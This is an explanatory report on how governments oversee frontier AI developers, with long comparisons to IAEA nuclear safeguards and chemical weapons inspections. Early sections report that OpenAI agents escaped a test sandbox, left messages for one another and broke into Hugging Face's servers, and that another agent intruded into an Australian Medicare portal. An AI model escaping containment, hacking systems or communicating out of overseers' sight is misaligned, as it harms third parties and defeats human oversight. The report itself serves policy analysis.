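# Government oversight of private AI developers: step-by-step agreements, reciprocal obligations and why firms resist monitoring

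## Who oversees AI developers, and what oversight asks of them

Government oversight of AI developers means that a state learns what the companies building the most capable AI models are doing and, where it has the power, makes them change or stop. These companies, called frontier developers, train general-purpose models that write text and software, answer questions and, when run as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the best-known frontier developers are American, but China has some too, including DeepSeek. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

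Monitoring means that someone outside the company regularly collects facts about its models, tests, security and incidents. Oversight includes monitoring, but also the power to require a change or stop an activity. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a party does what it has promised, using evidence that does not rest on its word. All three are harder in AI policy because the companies hold most of the evidence.

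### What a government cannot see from outside

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A frontier AI model is harder to obtain for testing than a car. It consists of a vast set of numbers (the weights) on the developer's computers, and nobody can reliably tell what it can do by inspecting them, so someone has to run it on tests. Customers can test the released version, which has safeguards that make it refuse some requests, but not versions without those safeguards or models that the developer keeps to itself. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, it withheld it from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers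 lurking in AI* (2026).

Security is just as hard to judge from outside the company. Only insiders can observe how well it protects its models' weights from theft, or how well it isolates the environments in which it tests dangerous abilities. If a test goes wrong, the company's logs contain the fullest record of it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the internal agent was working on a research question about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to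 the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there came across the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

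The first notice came 83 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least the last 29 of those days. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it now thought it better to inform them early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. That admission matters more than the delay, because the break-in happened on the government's own portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded that government systems had failed to detect it. The finding that the agent reached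 no patient records also came first from OpenAI's own review, though Albanese said the evidence so far pointed to no broader compromise of the network.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing old training and test runs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It had started the review because of a more serious event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

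OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own chronology of the incident. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They found ways out, searched outside services for the test answers, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in a post that, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, did not identify OpenAI as the source. An alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

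In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. If a government had asked them that week whether the test environments were sealed, they might have given an honest but wrong answer.

The attack affected policy, mostly by speeding up work that others had already begun. The day after OpenAI disclosed it, Representative Jay Obernolte cited it at a House hearing as proof that the American government's AI testing centre needed support, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill to give the centre a basis in law had cleared committee a month earlier. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the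 minister for AI on 4 September. Its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), lists the agents' escape first among the matters on which the committee requests an update. The review that followed the attack has also led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. In Australia, the Medicare case strengthened the government's position in seeking AI safety legislation in 2027.

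### The British and American testing bodies

Two government bodies do most of the official testing that appears in the AI cases. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government with more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after their release, by agreement with the developers, and advises ministers and allied governments on its findings. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), who changed the name as technology secretary, explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious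 plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period it covers.

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was originally the US AI Safety Institute, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September under which the government is to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The center's new name fits that order, as Trump prefers "super intelligence".

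CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. ABC News put that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* added a government loan that brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million, and found that AISI has almost six times as much. Either figure for CAISI is small beside what the companies spend. OpenAI has said that it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own records for past misbehaviour by its agents, a rate that would use up CAISI's regular annual allocation in less than three weeks.

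Neither body can give a developer orders. The American one has also lost some of its independence and shares less with the public. It stopped publishing its assessments of models in the summer of 2026, and by November it had no permanent director and its officials had instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

### A scale of oversight

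The ways of closing the information gap form a rough scale, based on how much an outsider learns and what the outsider can do with that knowledge. The six steps are public pledges, incident reports, document access, pre-release tests, resident inspectors and the power to block.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a published pledge by the companies, but in November the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether they were keeping it, according to ABC News.

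An incident report gives the facts of a particular event. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was one, and the company chose when and where to send it. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Such a law could set a deadline and specify who receives the report, but a company can report only what it has found, and in the Medicare case OpenAI did not find the incident until August.

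An outsider with document access reads the underlying records instead of the company's summary. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, investigated why the agents had acted as they did. They published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. Neither group is a government body, and an inquiry like theirs is only as complete as the records the developer hands over.

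A pre-release test lets the outsider examine the model itself before customers can use it, which gives much stronger evidence than a document. AISI received Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, the only government organisation outside the United States to do so, and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But such a test covers only what a company is about to release, or at least chooses to submit. The attack on Hugging Face was driven by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

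A resident inspector could have been better placed, because someone who works on site month after month can see models that never reach customers. American nuclear power plants have resident inspectors. The AI equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. CityNews lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals before the US Congress in December 2026, and this would require a similar arrangement.

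The last step is the power to block, and the United States has used it. Earlier in 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, the government's own testing body, had little to do with the decision. It appears to have tested the model only days before the model went offline, and according to Transformer the outcome owed more to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. The scale therefore ranks measures by strength, not by the order in which governments adopt them, and a government can have the power to block a model while knowing little about what the model does.

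### How a treaty reaches a private company

Treaties are agreements between states, so a treaty on AI would bind companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek only indirectly. If several states agreed to international inspection of large training runs, each would first ratify the treaty, which would bind the state itself. Its legislature would then normally pass a law requiring anyone who trains such models on its territory to accept inspection, with penalties for refusal. A national authority would collect declarations from the companies, forward them to the treaty's secretariat, and secure access for international inspectors, with a warrant if necessary. A company that kept the inspectors out would be breaking national law, and a state that let it do so would be breaking the treaty. Nuclear inspectors gain access to privately owned plants this way.

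The process can fail at any step. A government may sign the treaty and never pass the law, or pass one that defines more narrowly what companies must declare. But a treaty would give a country in Australia's position a claim against the US government, which has far more hold over OpenAI. The company's staff and records are largely outside Australia, and when the inquiry sat in Sydney its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon in his place. No treaty in force provides for inspections of frontier developers.

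### Three kinds of reciprocity

Whether a government or a company accepts oversight depends partly on what it gets in return. Reciprocity between states means that each state allows the same inspection of firms on its own territory that it asks of other states. If the United States wanted international inspectors in Chinese data centres, it would have to admit them to American ones.

A government can also be asked to apply its rules for AI firms to its own laboratories and armed forces. Under this kind of reciprocity within a state, a defence ministry whose AI agent broke out of a test environment would have to report it, just as OpenAI would.

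Under a reciprocal agreement, the company gives the government access, and in return the government offers confidentiality for trade secrets, information about threats, or legal protection. AISI's testing is already partly reciprocal. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, so the companies got useful security work by giving it access.

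Governments faced three questions about overseeing nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, ozone-destroying gases and hazardous industrial plants well before they faced the same questions about AI. The first is whether a weak or voluntary agreement can become real oversight and, if so, what makes that happen. The second is whether states will accept for themselves and their own firms what they ask of others. The third is why firms resist monitoring, even when, like OpenAI in Sydney, they say they would welcome more of it.

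## Nuclear safeguards: inspections of private plants and the nuclear powers' offer to accept them

Governments have more experience with nuclear inspections than with any other kind of international inspection. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and their checks are called safeguards. They look for signs that a state has diverted uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses, such as generating electricity, to making weapons. Many of the plants they visit belong to private companies.

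### From small reactors to whole countries

The first rules, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the nuclear material in them and small research facilities. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The rules exempted mines, ore-processing plants and small national stocks, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 200 grams of plutonium. They bound a state only once it had signed a specific agreement. They covered whatever the IAEA had supplied and anything else the state chose to submit, so a country that built its own reactor and fuelled it with its own uranium had no obligations under them.

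Though narrow in scope, the 1961 document already contained most of what inspectors rely on today. The state had to submit a plant's design for examination, keep records, send regular reports and admit inspectors. It also had to notify the IAEA within 48 hours if an unusual amount of material went missing. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, scheduled a general review after two years.

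The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) soon extended the rules to reactors of 100 megawatts and above. The legal scholar Willrich dates the start of a fully revised system to September 1965. By the end of the decade, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the rules could cover all of a state's declared nuclear plants.

These steps came about because reactors were getting bigger and the Board had planned from the start to add other plants as the need arose, not because of a scandal. According to a negotiating history that Baker cites, officials held back from anything more ambitious until states had some experience of being inspected. The United States helped to provide that experience in 1962, when it opened four of its reactors, one of them a power reactor, to IAEA inspectors who wanted to try out their methods on different kinds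 of plant, as White-Horton and Lane recount in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required states without nuclear weapons to promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, previously optional, on all the nuclear material on their territory. Baker traces the political will behind the treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The IAEA negotiated a standard text for the safeguards, INFCIRC/153, and agreements based on it are usually called comprehensive safeguards agreements. The treaty did not require the five states it recognised as nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards.

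India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. All four built nuclear weapons. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Brazil considered the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and that Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option open, though both eventually joined. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA still inspects only particular plants and materials, much as it did everywhere in the 1960s.

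### What Iraq changed

A comprehensive agreement covered all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors spent their time at the plants the state had declared and had little means of finding others. Baker collects several explanations, but notes that the experts who offer them usually cite little evidence. According to these explanations, negotiators around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They thought most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own, and they doubted that governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked. They also knew of no good methods for finding hidden plants.

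Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received regular inspections, but it still came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings the inspectors visited. The programme became known only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA first determined that its existing agreements already gave it powers it had not been using, to demand design information earlier and to take environmental samples. Sampling means wiping surfaces and testing the cloth for stray particles of uranium or plutonium. Inspectors began doing both without waiting for a new treaty. Wider access needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a standard text for it, the Model Additional Protocol. The IAEA attributes this step to Iraq and to later events in North Korea, where inspectors had found that the government was under-reporting its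 plutonium.

Under an Additional Protocol, a state declares much more than before, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else in the country. The notice period for inspections at declared plants can fall from 24 hours to two. In return, the IAEA inspects declared plants less often once it has concluded that the country has no hidden nuclear activities.

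Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and many have not. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, of which 144 also had a protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found 47 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024. Another four (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had neither. More than 25 years after the reform, about a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons remain under the system that failed in Iraq. The IAEA will vouch for the material these states have declared, but not for the absence of secret plants.

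Baker's review of the record supports the distinction. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while bound only by comprehensive agreements, and the inspectors missed them. Yet he found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. He also knows of no major failure where a protocol was in force, although he describes the protocols as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes.

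Iran has since exposed a different weakness, which is that the IAEA cannot compel a state to readmit inspectors. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped its inspections there after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in a 2026 statement to the agency's Board that Iran's lack of cooperation had left the agency unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. This material was already in the accounting system, and the agreement covering it was still legally in force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can only report such a matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

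### How an inspector gets into a private plant

The IAEA's agreement is with the state, so the state must first oblige its companies to keep accounts. An operator divides its plant into areas and records the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one. The basic sum is the same as for a warehouse:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

An area that starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100 should hold 420. If a physical count finds 419.5, the missing half kilogram could be measurement error or theft, and inspectors have to judge which is more likely. Their benchmark is the amount the IAEA considers enough for one weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics quoted by Baker argue that a bomb could take between an eighth and a half of the official amounts. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on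 how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they choose items at random. If a plant has 200 containers and someone has removed a little material from 20 of them, an inspector who carefully measures 22 containers has about a 91% chance of picking at least one of the 20. The agency aims for 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material. Seals and cameras reduce the work, because a container that nobody has opened since the last visit does not need to be measured again.

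*IAEA Safeguards*, a guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how safeguards apply to an American company. Federal regulations require NRC-licensed plants to comply with the US agreement with the IAEA. When the IAEA selects a plant, the NRC notifies the operator, who fills in a long questionnaire about the building and the flow of material through it. The operator, the government and the IAEA then negotiate the details of the inspections, which the IAEA records in a "facility attachment" for that plant. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors, who examine records, take measurements and samples, and service their own equipment.

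Companies worried from the beginning about what inspectors might learn. The 1961 rules forbade IAEA staff to disclose industrial secrets and allowed them to test a plant's instruments only as much as needed to check that they worked, "without reference to their design". Japan later pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. In the American system, an operator can shield a process or information that the government considers sensitive if it makes a reasonable effort to supply the necessary data in another way (chemical weapons inspectors call a similar practice managed access). In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no complaint about one from any inspected government. That is a strong record, but the agency was reporting on itself, and a company whose process had been copied might never find out how.

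The state can also refuse a particular inspector. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and if the government objects to one, the agency has to propose another. A government that keeps refusing until inspections become impossible can expect the Director General to take the matter to the Board. The right belongs to the state, so a company that distrusts an inspector has to persuade its government to object. White-Horton and Lane report that in the United States, staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory check before a visit that each visitor is on the list of accepted inspectors.

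### The offers of December 1967

While diplomats were drafting the NPT, governments without nuclear weapons saw that inspectors would enter their own companies' nuclear plants but not those of American and British competitors. West Germany and Japan, which were building large civil nuclear industries, had the most to lose. Inspections took up operators' time and sometimes interrupted production. They also carried a risk of espionage, since an IAEA inspector could come from a competitor's country or from the Soviet bloc. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, already inspected plants in West Germany and neighbouring countries. According to a declassified U.S. State Department history, American negotiators believed that the treaty had to let those inspections continue.

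President Lyndon Johnson replied to the complaint on 2 December 1967, saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the treaty. The offer explicitly covered private plants, including the fuel in reactors owned by electricity companies. Britain made a similar offer the same month. President Jimmy Carter (1978) wrote in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards* that Johnson made the offer to show that safeguards would put no country at a commercial disadvantage.

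Turning the American offer into law took 13 years. The IAEA's Board approved an agreement in 1976, Carter sent it to the Senate in 1978, and it took effect in 1980. The other four nuclear powers also concluded these "voluntary-offer agreements". According to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), the American and British texts are about as broad as Johnson's promise, while China, France and the Soviet Union offered less. The European Commission (1979) expected the detailed rules for Britain to produce safeguards similar to those in other European Community states.

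The national security exclusion gives the host government a great deal of control. Under the American agreement, the United States draws up a list of eligible plants and can add or remove entries as it sees fit. Federal agencies decide whether a plant has direct national security significance, and Congress reviews the list before it goes to the IAEA, which can then choose from it. The text published by the IAEA also allows the United States to withdraw material from safeguards under certain procedures. Japan has no equivalent right to exclude a plant just because its government would prefer inspectors not to see it.

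### Plants offered and plants inspected

About 300 American facilities were on the list in 2017. The IAEA had inspected about 20 of them since 1981, according to White-Horton and Lane. In the first decade it made 209 inspections at 14 facilities, including six nuclear power stations, six reactor fuel plants and a uranium enrichment plant. The Germans and Japanese had envisaged visits of this kind.

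After 1994 the inspectors turned to government facilities. The US government had begun to put uranium and plutonium left over from its weapons programme under safeguards, and the IAEA carried out more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy facilities, roughly three-quarters of all the visits that White-Horton and Lane record. By December 2020 the NRC listed only one US facility under inspection, a government vault at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four private plants were sending the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material but were not regularly inspected.

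The other nuclear powers also have few facilities under safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace, using IAEA data for 2019, lists three in China, three in France, three in Britain and one in Russia. With the American vault, that makes 11 in the five countries.

The low numbers are mostly the IAEA's own choice. Arms Control Wonk explains that inspections cost money, and that the agency learns almost nothing about the spread of weapons by checking one more plant in a country that is allowed to have them. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, approved new inspections in these countries only if they had a specific benefit or somebody else paid. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1996 that safeguarding all the nuclear material at about 875 sites in the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspectors' work a year, when the IAEA's existing inspections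 took 8,200. The NRC says that the IAEA tends to pick plants involved in international trade, plants where it can develop methods for use elsewhere, and plants that the US government has asked it to inspect.

The United States accepted the Additional Protocol on similar terms, and it took effect there in 2009. The NRC has since submitted several hundred entries about the companies and institutions it licenses. An official notice republished by Visual Compliance lists what American companies may have to declare, including mining, equipment manufacturing, exports and research. But the national security exclusion is wider than the one in the 1980 agreement, which refers to facilities. White-Horton and Lane describe a rule that also keeps inspectors away from locations and information associated with activities of direct national security significance. The protocol was designed to find what states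 have hidden, but this exclusion lets the American government decide what to withhold from inspectors.

### Reciprocity or gesture

One can read the nuclear powers' offer as a gesture. A Japanese electricity company that complained in 1967 about unequal treatment could make much the same complaint today, because its reactors are regularly inspected and American reactors are not. The United States decides which plants are eligible, and its military programme was never part of the offer. At a Board meeting in June 2013, 45 years after the treaty opened for signature, one governor urged the nuclear powers to put more of their plants under safeguards. Arms Control Wonk concludes that "political and economic realities" compromised the original aim of equal treatment.

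The case for taking the offer seriously starts with its purpose, which was to answer complaints about commercial fairness. Inspectors weren't needed to find out whether the United States was making nuclear weapons. Johnson made nearly the whole American civil nuclear industry liable to inspection, and the IAEA inspected some commercially sensitive plants, including the one for enriching uranium. Visits to private plants later dwindled because of the agency's budget and priorities, with no sign that the United States was turning inspectors away. Baker cites accounts of the negotiations that describe the nuclear powers' offers as critical in easing fears of commercial disadvantage, both for the original treaty and for the Additional Protocol.

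The dates partly support that account. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, several years before the American agreement took effect, so a promise was evidently enough for them. But both were also allies that depended on American protection, and nobody can say what they would have done without the offer.

On balance, the offers created real legal reciprocity between countries but had little practical effect at most American plants. The daily burden of inspection remained very unequal, yet the offers helped bring the main industrial competitors into the treaty. They did much less to create reciprocity between a government and its own private firms. The US government eventually chose to open some stores of surplus weapons material to inspectors, but its active weapons programme stayed closed.

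### What does not carry over to AI

Baker examined whether states could verify an AI treaty in a similar way and cautiously concluded that they could. He did most of the research as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own. He proposes that inspectors track the specialised chips on which companies train large models, much as they now track uranium. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and mechanisms built into them could record how they are used. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to that of nuclear inspections or lower. The plan depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote, including ways to check how a chip has been used without exposing a company's data.

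The accounting sum works for plutonium because taking 8 kilograms leaves the store 8 kilograms short. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a count of the developer's files would still balance. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that a cloth can pick up, and Baker knows of no equivalent trace for AI. Quarterly visits make sense if turning the diverted material into a bomb takes months, but a thief could start using stolen weights within hours.

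Nuclear inspectors can also work without learning how a company's best centrifuge is designed. Baker considers it unclear whether AI inspectors could learn enough with such limited access. The national security exclusion would also be harder to apply to AI. Military and civilian nuclear work can usually be kept in separate buildings, but a developer could run a model for the armed forces and a model for the public in the same data centre.

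The largest difference is what inspectors need to find out. For most purposes, an IAEA inspector needs to know where the material is and how much there is, because the danger of plutonium is already well understood. An AI inspector would need to know what a model can do and how it behaves, and a chip inventory would not show this. In July 2026, a perfect count of OpenAI's chips would not have revealed that its agents had left their test environment and were breaking into Hugging Face.

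## Chemical and biological weapons: one industry accepted inspectors, another did not

In the 1990s governments tried to bring inspectors into two more industries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. In 1995 diplomats began negotiating a protocol to add them, but American drug companies opposed its central provisions, and the United States rejected it in July 2001.

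Unlike the nuclear treaty, neither convention lets a few members keep the weapons. The United States had to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checked the work. It destroyed the last of its declared stocks in July 2023. Inspectors returned in October 2025 to confirm the disposal of leftover weapon components from the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The American government therefore opened its own military programme, as well as private industry, to inspectors.

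### How chemical companies helped to write a treaty

A ban on chemical weapons had to cover civilian industry, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, is a raw material for plastics.

American chemical producers were wary of inspection at first, because a visitor who saw the temperature, pressure and catalyst in a reactor might learn trade secrets valuable to a competitor. But their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), helped shape the treaty instead of opposing it. During the 1980s its specialists advised American officials and met the negotiators in Geneva. They explained what records plants already kept and pressed for quantity thresholds, limits on inspectors' access and strict confidentiality rules.

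The American government also had to decide how much inspection it could tolerate. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty with short-notice inspections that no state could refuse. The strictest inspections applied to sites that a government owned or controlled. The Soviet Union objected that this rule covered practically all Soviet industry but left out private American plants, and the United States widened the proposal two years later. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections without a right of refusal. American officials then had to consider more seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own secret military sites, and in 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker version.

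Trials helped to settle what inspectors could see. From the late 1980s, several governments held National Trial Inspections, in which officials played the part of international inspectors at working chemical plants. The first American trial took place in 1989 at a West Virginia plant owned by the Dutch company Akzo. Britain also practised challenge inspections at military sites. Hosts found that they could protect most secrets if they prepared well, and the exercises produced a list of practical techniques. A study published by the Italian institute IAI while the convention was still in draft used the trial results to identify ways to keep secrets from leaking during inspections.

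By 1997, when the Senate debated ratification, the CMA was among the treaty's most active supporters, partly because of trade. The convention bans trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside it, and from 2000 it extended the ban to a second group with some commercial uses. If the United States had stayed out, American firms would have lost foreign customers and suppliers. The CMA, which had an interest in the outcome, put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year, only about 1% of American chemical exports at the time. But staying out would have done little to spare the large companies from inspection, since inspectors would still have visited their plants in Europe and Japan.

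The industry also cared about its reputation. Western companies had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used in the 1980s, and chemical makers wanted a public way to show that their products did not end up in weapons. The expected burden was also small, because most affected American companies would only have to fill in a form.

Some senators argued that the treaty would let foreign spies into American factories. That argument was hard to defend when the factories' owners were asking for the treaty, which the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26. But the companies had spent more than a decade shaping its rules, so their support is poor evidence that they would have accepted whatever governments proposed.

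### From a company's declaration to the final report

Each year, plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities report their activities to a national authority, which sends the information to the OPCW. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. Large producers of other organic chemicals must also report, because their equipment could be adapted to make weapons.

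The notice periods and time limits below come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms by the UK National Authority. The inspection totals are the OPCW's figures for 2025.

| Type of site | Chemicals | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no other use | 24 hours | None | 11 |
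| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients with limited commercial use | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients with large commercial uses | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other production sites | Unlisted organic chemicals, usually over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

An algorithm selects the sites, taking into account a plant's risk and the date of its last inspection. Inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average. For Schedule 3 and other production sites, the UK National Authority says it cannot predict the interval.

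Suppose an American plant has declared that it used 40 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical last year. When the OPCW selects the plant for inspection, the State Department notifies the company, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks whether it consents. If the company refuses, officials seek an administrative warrant, according to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. A government team can arrive early to help the company prepare, and it stays with the inspectors throughout the visit.

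A team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they plan to take samples. The company first briefs them, for no more than three hours, on the site, its products and its safety rules. The inspectors may then tour the site before agreeing a plan with their hosts. They follow the process lines, look at storage and waste areas, and compare the declared 40 tonnes with purchase, stock and production records. They check whether the declaration is accurate, whether any of the chemical has gone elsewhere and whether the plant has made anything on Schedule 1.

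Before leaving, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. The company and its government escorts check the draft for errors, and the leaders of the inspection and escort teams sign it. The OPCW sends a final report to the American government about two weeks after the inspectors get home. There is no pass or fail grade. The company receives a copy of the report and can comment on it, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). The company must also tell BIS within 90 days what the inspection cost, including staff time, legal fees and any lost production.

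The OPCW carried out 200 of these industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the annual target it abandoned during the Covid pandemic. In March 2026, however, the Director-General warned that the agency might be unable to complete the year's programme because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states. Late payments by governments had already forced the agency to use up its reserve fund in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

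### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Managed access lets a company hide anything inspectors do not need to see to answer their question. BIS advises American plants to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, put away papers, black out irrelevant parts of records and plan routes that avoid certain areas. A company can also limit how many inspectors enter a room. If it covers a control panel that shows reaction conditions, inspectors can still trace the pipes, read the stock records or test a sample for listed chemicals. Their instruments can be set to report only substances on the OPCW's list.

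BIS treats information as confidential only if the plant has marked it, which favours large firms with experienced lawyers. A small manufacturer may not realise until the visit is under way that a batch record shows how it makes a product.

The convention's Confidentiality Annex, which sets rules on secrecy, is as legally binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only what their mandate requires and may not record unrelated information they come across. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. When the OPCW decides how closely to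 guard a document, it considers the harm that disclosure would do to a commercial firm.

The annex requires the Director-General to investigate if there is enough evidence of a leak. But it also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a company could prove a leak and still receive nothing from the agency. The 1998 US implementing law partly filled this gap by letting companies claim compensation from the US government.

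### The inspection that nobody has requested

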